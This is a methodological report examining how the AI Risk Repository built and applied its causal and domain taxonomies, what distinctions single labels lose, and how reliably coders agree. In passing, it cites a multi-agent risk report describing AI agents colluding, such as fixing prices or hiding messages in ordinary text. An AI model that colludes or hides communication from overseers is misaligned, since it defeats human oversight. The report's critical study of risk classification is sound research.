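For the Causal Taxonomy, the team started from Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI. It was the fifth most cited document in the collection, with 116 citations, and they considered it simple and comprehensive, with good enough definitions. Yampolskiy combined two periods, before and after deployment, with four causes to get eight pathways. An AI system could become dangerous because someone made it so on purpose or by mistake, because of its environment, or independently, for instance by improving itself. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain belongs to the pathway "on purpose, after deployment".

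"On purpose" means both that the cause lies outside the system and that somebody intended it. The team separated these two ideas before coding anything, and added options for rows that were unclear or covered more than one case.

| Factor | Options at the start | Final options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause, later actor, now entity | Internal, external, both, unclear | Human, AI, other |
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, both, environmental, unclear | Intentional, unintentional, other |
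| Timing | Pre-deployment, post-deployment, both, unclear | Pre-deployment, post-deployment, other |

The first version allowed 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 combinations of codes. Three authors tried it on a set of rows and had trouble with "cause", which seemed to include intent, timing and much else. They had mostly been recording who acted, so they replaced "cause" with "actor". They also found that they had used "environmental" only for risks with no actor, and moved it from intent to actor. They replaced "unclear" with "ambiguous" because coders could too easily confuse "unclear" with "unintentional". Because one paper mentioned aliens, they kept a separate option for actors that were neither human nor AI.

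In the second round, two authors coded more rows and concluded that two main options per factor would cover most of the clearly specified risks. They put everything else, including "both", "ambiguous" and "environmental", into "other". This reduced the possible combinations from 80 to 27 (3 × 3 × 3). Coding became simpler, but "other" now combined different kinds of cases. In the first release, "other" accounted for 15% of the codes for entity, 27% for intent and 24% for timing.

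In the third round, four experts and potential users reviewed the taxonomy. One objected to the word "actor" because it implies that tools are agents, noting that people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The team changed the word to "entity". Two coders had found the definitions of intent too vague, so the team rewrote them. A risk is now intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. Another expert asked the team to add severity and probability, which it left for future work.

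Replacing "cause" with "entity" can change how a risk is coded. In the log, "AI is trained with incomplete data" is an example of an external cause. By that standard, the biased hiring tool has an external cause too, because its developers trained it on skewed records. A coder using the final version has to decide whose decision or action the row describes. If the row describes only the tool ranking women lower, the coder will probably choose "AI", and the code won't show the developers' part. In the repository, 71% of the rows on unfair discrimination have "AI" as the entity.

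The coding of intent changed even more. When the team first coded Yampolskiy's pathways, they marked a system that becomes dangerous on its own as "unintentional". In the current database, 51% of the rows on AI pursuing its own goals are coded both "AI" and "intentional", because the new definition can apply to an AI system's goals as well as a person's. A reader who assumes that "intentional" means a person wanted the harm would misread about half of those rows.

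### What a different starting point might have produced

The log records only one starting framework for each taxonomy, so it cannot show how much the choice mattered. Any claim about what another framework would have led to is inference, but two other documents from the original collection make useful comparisons.

A 2023 taxonomy by Renee Shelby and colleagues sorts risks by type of harm. The repository places its entries in ten subdomains, none of them in the seventh domain. Nine of the ten also have entries from the Weidinger paper. If the Domain Taxonomy had started from Shelby's categories, many of the same risks would not have fit, including unreliable systems, hostile AI goals and opaque models. The final list of subjects would probably have been similar.

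A taxonomy based on harms would probably have grouped the risks differently. Suppose a pensioner loses her savings to a scammer who has cloned her grandson's voice, and a qualified applicant loses a salary because of a biased hiring tool. Both lose money, so a taxonomy of harms could put them together, but the repository puts the first under malicious actors and the second under discrimination. Its subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also includes student plagiarism and humiliating sexual images. These all involve misuse, but they harm different people in quite different ways, so a harm-based taxonomy would have good reason to separate them. It might have no domain for malicious actors at all.

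It would also have struggled with entries such as "lack of transparency", which, like a missing fail-safe, is not itself a harm. The team would have had to broaden the definition of "harm" or move these entries to the Causal Taxonomy. Moving them might have produced a more detailed taxonomy of risk sources, and a Causal Taxonomy that covered more than entity, intent and timing.

Critch and Russell offer an alternative to Yampolskiy. They classify harms to society by accountability, using a series of yes-or-no questions:

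| Question about the AI technology | If no | If yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating it? | Diffusion of responsibility | Next question |
| Did its creators expect it to have a major impact? | "Bigger than expected" | Next question |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? | "Worse than expected" | Next question |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Willful indifference | Next question |
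| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization | State weaponization |

*TASRA* criticises Yampolskiy's taxonomy for assuming that the creators of an AI system share a single intention, when several systems built for different purposes may jointly cause a harm. The Causal Taxonomy still has no code for harms with several contributing systems. The flash crash would probably be coded as "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment", the same as a single chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose. If the team had started from *TASRA*, they might have included a factor for whether responsibility is concentrated or spread out.

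They might also have kept indifference apart from malice. If a vendor knows that its hiring tool disadvantages women and sells it anyway, Critch and Russell would call that willful indifference, provided the tool is used widely enough for the harm to count as societal. Under the repository's definition, the discrimination is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a coder could mark it "intentional", the same label as a terrorist attack. The difference would matter a great deal to a regulator deciding on penalties.

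*TASRA* would have had its own disadvantages as a starting point. Many rows contain little more than a phrase such as "Privacy risks", so a coder could not work out what the creators expected. Its questions also cover only society-wide harms, so they would exclude the rejection of a single applicant.

Using fit as the test also has a more basic problem. Critch and Russell designed their tree to be exhaustive, so a coder with enough information can place any societal harm somewhere in it. If every risk were well described, none would be left over, and the revision would stop after one pass without showing whether the categories were any good. Critch and Russell recognise this, noting that one could sort harms exhaustively by whether the day of the month is a prime number and learn nothing from it.

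The repository's rows are public, so another team could test how much the starting taxonomy affects the final categories. They could recode the original 777 rows, starting from Shelby's taxonomy or *TASRA*, and check which pairs of risks still end up in the same category. Pairs that stay together from every starting point probably belong together, and any that separate would show where the original grouping depended on starting from the Weidinger and Yampolskiy frameworks.

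## Which distinctions disappear when each risk gets one category

Whatever categories a team settles on, somebody still has to put each row into one of them. For the AI Risk Repository, three of the authors shared this work, one to a row, which leaves open how often two people would have agreed. Slattery and colleagues describe three rules for the work:

- Code a risk as its source presents it, without adding an interpretation or guessing at intent.
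- If a risk fits more than one option of a causal factor, such as both before and after deployment, code that factor as "other".
- If a risk fits more than one subdomain, choose the single most relevant one.

The third rule is a compromise. The options of each causal factor are mutually exclusive, because "other" covers whatever falls between them, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks span several domains or subdomains. Choosing one anyway has the advantage that every row counts once and the shares add up to 100%. However, the label omits the second-best choice, no matter how close it was.

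### One entry, several possible homes

Slattery and colleagues give AI-generated disinformation as their example of an overlap, because it could belong under misinformation or misuse. An invented entry such as "Fake news tailored to each reader may leave voters unable to agree on basic facts" could plausibly fit at least four subdomains.

| Subdomain | What speaks for it |
| --- | --- |
| False or misleading information | The news is false |
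| Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Voters lose a shared picture of the facts |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | "Fake news" suggests that somebody wants to sway public opinion |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Each message is aimed at one person's beliefs |

Intent mainly separates misinformation from misuse in this taxonomy, but the entry doesn't mention intent, and a coder following the first rule isn't allowed to add it. Such an entry is therefore probably more likely to be coded under loss of consensus reality, where 59% of the rows have "other" for intent, compared with 11% under disinformation. If the entry had been worded "propagandists may use fake news", it would probably have been coded under misuse, even though the effect on voters would be the same. Someone who filters the database for either subdomain will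 find one version and miss the other.

The rule also affects the totals. Misinformation is the smallest of the seven domains, with 5% of the classified risks. The subdomain that contains disinformation has 6%, all of which counts towards misuse. If the team moved a third of those risks to misinformation, that domain would match human-computer interaction, at about 7%. Misinformation therefore ranks last partly because of what the literature covers and partly because of how the team separated it from misuse.

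Like disinformation, dangerous advice from a chatbot can fit several categories. Suppose a chatbot gives such advice to a user in a mental health crisis who has come to trust it. The repository's detailed description of toxic content includes hazardous or misleading advice on high-risk matters. Its description of false information lists mental health as a field where errors do particular damage, and its description of overreliance uses almost exactly this case as an example. Any of the three categories would be reasonable, so a researcher can't count the documents that raise concerns about chatbots and mental health by looking in only one.

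At least two of the category descriptions overlap. The description of disinformation and influence at scale includes a phishing scheme in which a criminal clones a relative's voice to get money or information, and the description of fraud and scams also includes this kind of voice cloning. A coder could use the published text to justify placing the risk in either category.

The "other" option in the Causal Taxonomy also loses information, because it does not separate "both" from "unknown". One of the paper's examples is an entry on the electricity, cooling water and rare metals that generative models need. The team coded its timing as "other" because the problem arises both before and after deployment. But the public website of the MIT AI Risk Initiative defines "other" for timing as "without a clearly specified time of occurrence". A visitor who sees that 46% of the rows on environmental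 harm have this code could easily conclude that the source papers were vague about when the damage happens, even though many of them may have stated clearly that it happens throughout.

### Categories that merged or moved

Some distinctions in the starting taxonomy disappeared during the revision. In *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) separate "observed" risks, for which there was already evidence from language models, from "anticipated" risks, which they considered likely enough to deserve attention. For observed risks, they describe the harm, give evidence and discuss remedies; they cover anticipated risks in less detail. Under stereotypes, an observed risk, they cite a test in which GPT-3, an early large language model, likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases.

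The repository's taxonomy dropped the labels "observed" and "anticipated", and some of its subdomains combine risks that had different labels. Weidinger and colleagues listed privacy breaches through leaks as observed and breaches through correct guesses about a person as anticipated, but the repository puts both in one subdomain. It also combines cheaper disinformation, which they listed as observed, with illegitimate surveillance and censorship, which they listed as anticipated. The repository's causal factor for timing doesn't preserve the distinction, because it records whether a risk arises before or after deployment. Hate speech and job losses can both be post-deployment risks, but in 2022 there was evidence from language models only for hate speech.

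There is a reasonable case for dropping the labels. Weidinger and colleagues expected more of the anticipated risks to be observed later, so a label from 2022 would mislead readers a few years on unless somebody updated it. Most of the other source documents probably have no such label either. Still, a safety team with a limited budget would want to know which of two risks has already happened. A column with the date of the first known case would have provided that information without becoming outdated.

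The merger of surveillance with disinformation is harder to justify. Slattery and colleagues point out in their description of the subdomain that a government or company can use personal data from surveillance to target its messages, and that surveillance, censorship and propaganda can together control what people see and believe. But surveillance harms the person being watched even if nobody ever sends them a message, and a false story can spread among people its author knows nothing about. The remedies also differ, since limits on police use of face recognition don't stop fake news.

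In the second draft of the taxonomy, the subdomain that covers surveillance was called "Disinformation and manipulation at scale", and no label mentioned surveillance. The third draft restored the word, but the published tables of changes list neither the removal nor the return. In the final version, 51% of the documents have an entry in this subdomain, but we can't tell from that figure how many of them discuss surveillance. Slattery and colleagues use data leaks and government surveillance as their example of two risks that people confuse under the word "privacy". Their taxonomy separates those two risks but groups surveillance with disinformation.

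The tables of changes also leave out the removal of the short-lived subcategory for lethal autonomous weapons. The reasoning appears in the description of the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Slattery and colleagues accept there that the risks of autonomous weapons are not limited to misuse, since a weapon may fail as other AI systems do and cause harm that nobody intended. But they treat these risks mostly as the result of deliberate decisions by the people who control the weapons.

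One could argue for either placement. If a drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the officer who launched it acted deliberately, but an engineer would call the event an image-recognition failure. The final scheme puts the row in a subdomain where 85% of the risks are intentional and 3% unintentional. That subdomain also includes malware and biological weapons, so its presence in 60% of documents doesn't show how many of them cover autonomous weapons. The line missing from the change table is a small record-keeping error, but it concerns one of the taxonomy's more debatable choices.

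### Three papers before and after coding

The repository publishes a list of the subdomains each source document covers, so readers can compare a paper's own scheme with what remains of it in the repository.

The repository spreads Critch and Russell's six accountability types over four subdomains. Its descriptions of three of these subdomains cite the paper and use recognisable examples from it, which shows where some of the types went. The other placements in the table are inferences from the list of four subdomains.

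| Type in Critch and Russell | Subdomain | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Governance failure | Probable, from what remains |
| "Bigger than expected" | Lack of capability or robustness | Lab leaks and addictive products appear in the description |
| "Worse than expected" | Lack of capability or robustness | Probable |
| Willful indifference | Competitive dynamics | The description quotes the paper's list of side effects |
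| Criminal weaponization | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Terrorism and disruption of law enforcement appear in the description |
| State weaponization | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Probable |

The Domain Taxonomy sorts by subject, so a reader interested in weapons can find Critch and Russell's paper under the right heading. But that heading doesn't show what the creators knew and wanted, which was the paper's original question. An army and a terrorist group end up in the same category, although Critch and Russell used their last question to separate them.

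Filing willful indifference under competitive dynamics also adds a cause that the original category did not have. A monopolist with no rivals could knowingly allow harm for profit, but under the new heading the same behaviour looks like the product of a race. Competition plays a large part in the paper, but under diffusion of responsibility. In one of the paper's stories, companies automate management because slower competitors fail, until a group of fully automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing trades mainly within itself. No single firm plans any harm, but the group eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

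The Causal Taxonomy might have captured some of this, since its "other" option covers ambiguous entities and harm that people and AI produce together. But the repository lists only "human" and "AI" as entities for this paper, even though one of the paper's six types is specifically for harms where nobody in particular is accountable.

Another of the paper's stories describes discriminatory hiring, but the repository has no entry from the paper under discrimination. In the story, employers use a free algorithm to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, some of them steal, the police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and the arrests confirm the predictions. Critch and Russell call the result a cycle of "deeply unfair socioeconomic discrimination". The team probably coded only the type of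 risk the story illustrates, because the story isn't itself a category. That follows the extraction rules, but someone using the repository to find papers on discriminatory hiring will not find this one.

The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, met the opposite fate, since all its entries share one subdomain. The report distinguishes three ways in which a group of AI agents can fail:

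- **Miscoordination**: the agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. In one test, driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for letting emergency vehicles pass blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios, although all of them wanted to clear it.
- **Conflict**: agents with different goals compete in harmful ways, for instance over scarce resources or in a military stand-off.
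- **Collusion**: the agents cooperate when people don't want them to, for instance by fixing prices or by hiding messages in ordinary text.

The three failures call for different precautions, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Exchanging messages would probably have helped the driving models clear the road, but it would also make it easier for pricing agents to fix prices. Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that contribute to these failures, including unequal information, feedback loops and security weaknesses that arise only between agents. Some of these factors would clearly also fit elsewhere in the taxonomy, such as in the subdomain for security vulnerabilities, but with only one category per risk, they all fall under "multi-agent risks".

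Merging the three failures into one subdomain loses less information than it might seem to, because the subdomain's description explains all three and the causal codes may separate some of the rows. A traffic jam that was no agent's goal should count as unintentional, while price-fixing that an agent has found profitable could count as intentional. In this subdomain, 43% of the risks are coded as unintentional and 28% as intentional.

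The third case is more serious. In *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, Coghlan and Parker (2023) adapt a scheme by the animal scientist David Fraser to distinguish five kinds of harm. Two are intentional: harm that the law allows, which could include AI that helps run an intensive chicken shed, and harm that society condemns, such as a poacher's use of a drone. Two are unintentional, either direct, as when a driverless car hits a dog, or indirect. The fifth is benefits from AI that animals miss out on. The team put every entry it coded by domain from this paper under environmental harm.

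The Causal Taxonomy preserves part of the scheme, because the paper's rows include both intentional and unintentional risks, but it can't separate legal from condemned harm or mark a missed benefit. The larger problem is that the domain label classes harm to animals as environmental harm, a view that Coghlan and Parker wrote the paper to correct. They argue that sentient animals matter for their own sake and that AI ethics overlooks them, with most guidelines written for people and, to a limited degree, the environment. They also object that the United Nations' development goals treat animals as natural "resources". The repository's description of environmental harm covers electricity, emissions, water, metals and damage to the built environment, but doesn't mention animals.

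Harm to an animal is not always harm to the environment, since the death of a dog hit by a car may have no effect on any ecosystem. *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a later paper that argues for including animals in such guidelines, uses "interests" to mean what makes a sentient animal's life go well or badly. A river or a forest has no interests in that sense. Coghlan and Parker, in a reply to a commentary on their own paper, list humans, the environment and animals separately as what regulation should protect from serious harm.

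In the repository's defence, Coghlan and Parker also stress that harms to people, animals and ecosystems often occur together. For example, factory farms pollute the air and water of poor districts, and sick animals pass on diseases. A coder who had to pick one of 24 subdomains had no better option than environmental harm. But rarity can't fully explain the missing category, because AI welfare has its own subdomain with entries from only two documents and less than 1% of the risks. The taxonomy therefore has no subdomain for harm to animals such as cows, which can feel, even though it has one for harm to AI systems, which may not be able to feel anything.

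### Causes in a list of effects

The labels also obscure what kind of thing a row describes. Slattery and colleagues in one place describe the Domain Taxonomy as a record of "consequent harms", but several subdomains are neither effects nor harms. Competitive dynamics is a reason companies release unsafe systems. Governance failure means rules or oversight are missing. Lack of transparency is a property of a system, which may stay opaque for years without hurting anyone.

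A simple test is whether anyone is worse off if nothing further happens. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic system that its developer rushed to market.

| What happens | Subdomain | What it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer skips tests to beat a competitor | Competitive dynamics | Cause |
| No regulator checks the product | Governance failure | Missing safeguard |
| Nobody can tell how it reaches its results | Lack of transparency or interpretability | Property of the system |
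| It fails on patients unlike those in its training data | Lack of capability or robustness | Failure |
| A doctor relies on it anyway | Overreliance and unsafe use | Unsafe behaviour |
| A patient goes untreated and dies | None specifically for it | Harm |

The events in the chain fall under five subdomains before anyone is hurt, and no subdomain is specifically for the death. Several descriptions mention physical harm as a possible consequence, but a taxonomy that classifies by effect has no category for bodily injury unless it comes from weapons or some form of mass harm. The AIAAIC taxonomy does have a category for physical harm.

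Competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack of transparency describe conditions that may or may not lead to harm, and together they account for about 8% of the classified risks. Security vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and lack of robustness also describe such conditions, and including them raises the share to about 28%. The exact figure depends on how one classifies each subdomain, since attacks on a system are events and some failures harm people immediately.

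Comparisons between subdomains can mislead because one subdomain may be a cause of another. Governance failure and environmental harm each have 4% of the risks, but governance failure is among the causes of environmental harm. The Causal Taxonomy doesn't solve this problem, because for a row on competitive dynamics it records who causes the competition, which is itself a cause of harm.

Slattery and colleagues discarded rows that didn't fit their definition of a risk, including a heading that read "Governance - Regulation" with no explanation of how regulation was a risk. A heading about weak regulation would presumably have passed. This filter is sensible if the aim is to keep what the literature calls a risk, and a company that uses the subdomains as a checklist may find it useful to be reminded that its oversight could fail. But it also means that "hazards and harms", a phrase the team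 uses elsewhere, describes the taxonomy better than "harms", though competitive dynamics fits even the broader phrase only loosely.

### How mixed are the subdomains?

Some subdomains collect rows that resemble one another, and others collect rows with little in common. Part of the difference can be measured. Slattery and colleagues publish, for every subdomain, the percentage of rows in which the causal entity is human, AI or other. They don't combine the three numbers into a single measure, but Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty from information theory, does so:

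H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three entities' shares of the rows, and H is the entropy in bits. It measures how uncertain we are about the entity of a row drawn at random. H is zero when all rows have the same entity and reaches its maximum, log₂ 3 (about 1.58 bits), when each entity has a third of the rows.

For fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, the shares are 81% human, 6% AI and 13% other, so the entropy is about 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.38 = 0.87 bits. For loss of human agency, the shares are 26%, 24% and 50%, so the entropy is about 0.51 + 0.49 + 0.50 = 1.50 bits. The entropies in the table were calculated for this report from rounded published percentages, so differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful.

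| Subdomain | Human | AI | Other | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 7% | 90% | 3% | 0.56 |
| False or misleading information | 4% | 87% | 9% | 0.67 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 81% | 6% | 13% | 0.87 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 72% | 11% | 17% | 1.13 |
| Compromise of privacy | 26% | 60% | 14% | 1.34 |
| Governance failure | 55% | 17% | 28% | 1.42 |
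| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 26% | 24% | 50% | 1.50 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 45% | 23% | 32% | 1.53 |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 23% | 36% | 41% | 1.55 |

Rows marked "other", which can mean either "both" or "unknown", explain only some of the high values. Without them, fraud drops to 0.36 bits out of a possible 1, but loss of human agency stays at almost exactly 1 because about half of its remaining rows list people and half list AI.

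Slattery and colleagues noticed the same pattern without using the formula. They single out privacy, overreliance, loss of agency and governance failure as subdomains with a mix of entities and intentions. They interpret this mix to mean that the literature on these risks is more contested or less coherent, or that the risks themselves are more complex.

Both are possible, but the definitions suggest a simpler explanation for at least two of the four. The repository defines loss of human agency as people delegating key decisions to AI systems, or AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. Because the definition covers both human and AI entities, authors who agree about both could still produce a 26 to 24 split. Similarly, about 42% of the privacy rows describe AI systems that compromise privacy unintentionally, and 12% describe people who do so on purpose. Authors can describe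 these different risks without disputing whether models leak data or thieves steal it. The percentages can't show whether authors disagree, because that would require comparing entries about the same event.

Low entropy doesn't prove that a subdomain is uniform either, because entropy detects a mixture only along the factor it is calculated for. Calculated for intent instead of entity, the entropy of disinformation and surveillance is just 0.50 bits, because 89% of the rows are intentional and almost all the rest are "other". Yet the subdomain combines two quite different activities, which intent can't distinguish because people do both on purpose. Power centralization has a middling entropy of 1.11 bits for entity, with 69% of its rows attributed to humans, but its entropy for intent is 1.58 bits, the maximum, because its rows divide almost equally between intentional, unintentional and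 "other".

### What the original wording preserves

Most of these distinctions are lost only in the labels. Each row of the database also keeps the source's own wording and the page number, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative lets anyone copy the full database as a spreadsheet. A risk filed under one category can therefore keep a description that also fits another, just as a history of espionage shelved under politics still covers history.

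A researcher can still separate surveillance from disinformation by re-sorting the subdomain they share. It holds about 6% of the 1,506 classified risks, or some 90 rows, which would take an hour and a half at a minute per row. A search for "autonomous weapons" should easily find those entries in any subdomain. The rows from the source papers should still show Critch and Russell's names for their types, the five kinds of animal harm, and the difference between collusion and conflict. Someone who dislikes the 24 subdomains can replace them with another scheme, or add a second column for other labels that fit. Very few of the source taxonomies include a comparable record, and without this one the three papers above would have been much harder to trace.

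The safeguard is less effective when a distinction was never part of a category's text. Weidinger and colleagues label only the anticipated risks and state once, in their introduction, that all unlabeled risks are observed. A row copied from their section on hate speech would therefore not show that the risk had been observed. The page number would lead a reader to that section, but not to the sentence in the introduction. The story of the arrest predictions is also in the paper but probably not in the row. Readers can still find such details by opening the source document.

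Searching the wording also brings back the problem the taxonomy was supposed to solve, which is that papers use different names for the same risk. A search for "animal" will miss an entry that uses "livestock" or "wildlife" instead, and a search for "surveillance" will miss one about tracking citizens. Users who already know the different names for a risk can recover nearly everything from the rows, but those who came to the repository to learn them have to rely on the labels.

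## Whether different coders assign the same categories

Each label in the AI Risk Repository reflects one person's reading of one row. A second person would have read some rows differently. If such differences are common, the totals depend on the coders as well as the literature. Researchers can measure this by having two people code the same items separately and comparing their answers.

### Measuring agreement

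The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two coders give the same answer. If two people read 100 passages from company reports to decide whether each one mentions a risk from AI, and they give the same answer on 90, their raw agreement is 90%.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First coder: yes | 40 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 passages. But each coder says yes half the time, and two people who tossed coins instead of reading would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

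κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each answer. In the example, Pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 for "yes" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for "no", which equals 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

The correction for chance is largest when coders give one answer most of the time. If each coder says yes to 90 of 100 passages and they still agree on 80, Pₑ rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11, because the coders never agree that a passage contains no risk. With seven or 24 categories, chance agreement is usually much lower, so raw agreement is less misleading.

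Kappa in this form needs one answer per item. When coders can give an item several labels, researchers often use Jaccard similarity, the number of labels the coders share divided by the number that either of them used:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one coder labels a passage about a biased hiring tool "unfair discrimination" and "lack of transparency", and the other chooses "unfair discrimination" and "overreliance", they share one of the three labels used, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.33. Jaccard similarity ignores the 21 subdomains that neither coder chose, so coders get no credit for agreeing that a subdomain doesn't apply. The measure also doesn't correct for chance agreement, as kappa does, so a Jaccard value of 0.6 and a kappa of 0.6 do not indicate the same level of agreement.

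All three measures assess reliability, which is whether coders agree, but not validity, which is whether the category they agree on is sound. For example, any careful coder would probably file a dog hit by a driverless car under environmental harm, because the repository has no better category for it. Coders could therefore agree perfectly on such rows, with a kappa of 1, even though the label misdescribes the harm.

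### What the repository's authors checked

Slattery and colleagues report two agreement figures, both for decisions about which documents to include rather than which categories to assign. Before screening titles and abstracts, two of them separately judged the same 23 randomly chosen records and agreed on 21 (91%). Later, two people read 10% of the full texts, about nine documents, and agreed on all of them.

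The screeners' 91% agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only about 1% of the screened records went on to a full reading, so a random 23 probably contained hardly any relevant papers. If each screener had accepted just one record, and each a different one, they would still have agreed on 21 of 23 (91%), but with a kappa slightly below zero.

There is no agreement figure for the categories, because a single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where that seemed useful. Discussion may well have improved the labels, but it does not show how often a second reviewer would have chosen differently. The people who had earlier copied the risks out of the documents also worked individually, after a period of calibration, and the paper does not report whether two of them would have divided a document into the same rows.

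Slattery and colleagues write that duplicate extraction and coding would have reduced the risk of bias or error, that they have not done a formal validation study with independent users, and that future work should test coders from outside the author team. They recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews and the seven domains as a structure for audits. A checklist is still useful if people disagree about where a danger belongs, as long as it helps them notice the danger. Disagreement matters more in an audit that counts problems by domain, because two auditors could find the same failures and report different totals for each domain.

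### Later tests of the same taxonomy

The most direct evidence on human coders comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of which AI risks 200 large companies publicly acknowledge. The researchers collected 7,085 passages from company documents and had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, decide whether the company acknowledged any AI risk in each passage and, if so, assign the passage to one or more of the 24 subdomains. To check the model, people independently coded a random sample of 500 passages, stratified by whether the passage acknowledged a risk.

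| Decision | Measure | Two people | The model and a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the passage acknowledge any AI risk? | Cohen's kappa | 0.43 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| Which of the 24 risks? | Mean Jaccard similarity | 0.48 to 0.64 | 0.51 to 0.76 |

The ranges cover different pairs of coders. The first row is more surprising because some pairs differed fairly often about whether there was a risk to classify at all, which they had to decide before choosing a category. The rules allow for such disagreement because a generic mention of "privacy concerns" counts only if the company explicitly links it to AI, and readers of a long passage about AI products will differ on whether the company has made that link.

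When coders choose among the 24 risks, the Jaccard value (J) is 0.5 if one coder assigns a single label and the other assigns the same label plus one more. A published example shows how easily coders could differ by one label. In it, Intel warns that language models can amplify society's biases, and that people can manipulate them into spreading "misinformation, phishing emails, or social engineering attacks". The labels are unfair discrimination and fraud. A second coder could defensibly add the subdomain for disinformation, which would make J 2/3, slightly above the value for the best human pair. Coders can therefore score in this range when they see overlapping risks in the same text, but a count of passages for one subdomain could still change noticeably with a different coder.

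The best and worst human pairs may not really have differed in skill if each pair shared only a hundred or so passages. The methods section gives the total of 500 passages but not how many each pair had in common. The standard error of kappa is roughly √(Pₒ(1 − Pₒ)/n) / (1 − Pₑ), which is 0.08 for the invented example with 100 passages. The 95% interval is then 0.44 to 0.76, about as wide as the whole range among the human pairs.

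The study by Saeri and colleagues is not fully independent of the repository, because five people are authors of both papers, so an outside test is still needed. Saeri and colleagues describe the subdomains as "designed to be mutually exclusive", but according to the repository paper, many risks span several. The Jaccard values can't show which description is right, because a passage may get two labels for mentioning two separate risks.

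In the company study, a human reviewer looked at all the evidence for each company and each risk before deciding whether the company had acknowledged it. This protects the results against isolated labelling errors by the model, but the methods section gives no agreement figure for these final decisions, which determine the published percentages. For the earlier step of deciding which documents to include, the model's recommendations matched 80% of 86 human decisions, again without a correction for chance.

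### Agreement on seven domains

With seven broad domains instead of 24 subdomains, models have matched human labels more closely. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, coded 300 negative impacts of AI from news articles by hand, giving each one domain. They then had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, do the same and compared the results with an F1 score, which combines two quantities:

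- **Precision**: of the items the model put in a category, the share that people also put there.
- **Recall**: of the items people put in a category, the share that the model also put there.

The model's macro-averaged F1 score was 0.90. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the macro-average is the plain mean over the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The model scored lowest on human-computer interaction, at 0.76, and matched the human labels perfectly on AI system safety.

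The task was easier than classifying raw text, because GPT-4o had already summarised each impact in a sentence. The low score for human-computer interaction still makes sense. A story about doctors who accept an AI system's output without enough scrutiny fits that domain, but if the output was wrong, the story also fits system failure. Allaham and colleagues do not report how often human annotators agreed, so the score of 0.76 could reflect either a weak model or a category on which people would also have disagreed.

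*The AI Model Risk Catalog* reports a test that comes closer to recoding the repository itself. The researchers used their GPT-4o prompt to classify the risks in an earlier version of the repository, then compared the results with the existing seven-domain labels. The model matched 83% of those labels, with a macro-averaged F1 of 81%. If chance agreement were about 20%, which is plausible for seven domains of unequal size, kappa would be about 0.79.

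Most of the mismatches involved risks that the model had placed under malicious actors (32), misinformation (26) or AI system safety (22). On closer inspection, the researchers concluded that these were not necessarily errors, though they don't count how many were defensible. Two of their examples show different reasons for a mismatch:

| Entry | Repository | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous actors can accumulate resources online, as Bitcoin's inventor Satoshi Nakamoto did | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Malicious actors and misuse |
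| AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and bias, and leak private data | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |

The first entry probably comes from an argument that an AI system could gather resources in the same way. Someone with the source document open would know that, but the sentence by itself is about people. The second entry names three domains, and privacy would have been as good an answer as the two that were given. Training wouldn't make coders agree on it reliably, because they have to pick one category per risk and the text gives no basis for picking just one.

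The researchers call the repository's labels the ground truth for this test, but each label is a single reviewer's judgement, so the 83% measures agreement between the model and whichever reviewer coded the row. This result is hard to interpret without a figure for how often two reviewers would agree. If they would also have agreed on 83% of rows, the model did as well as a person could, but if they would have agreed on 95%, it did considerably worse.

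The same paper unintentionally shows why coders should work blind. For risks taken from developers' own documentation, the model agreed with a hand-coded sample on 84% of 50 items. The researchers then reviewed the model's classifications of all 2,863 risks in the catalogue and found less than 1% misclassified. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since the 95% interval for 42 out of 50 runs from about 71% to 92%. A likelier explanation is that the second check was easier to pass. A reviewer who sees "misinformation" next to an entry only has to find it acceptable, whereas a blind coder has to choose it independently.

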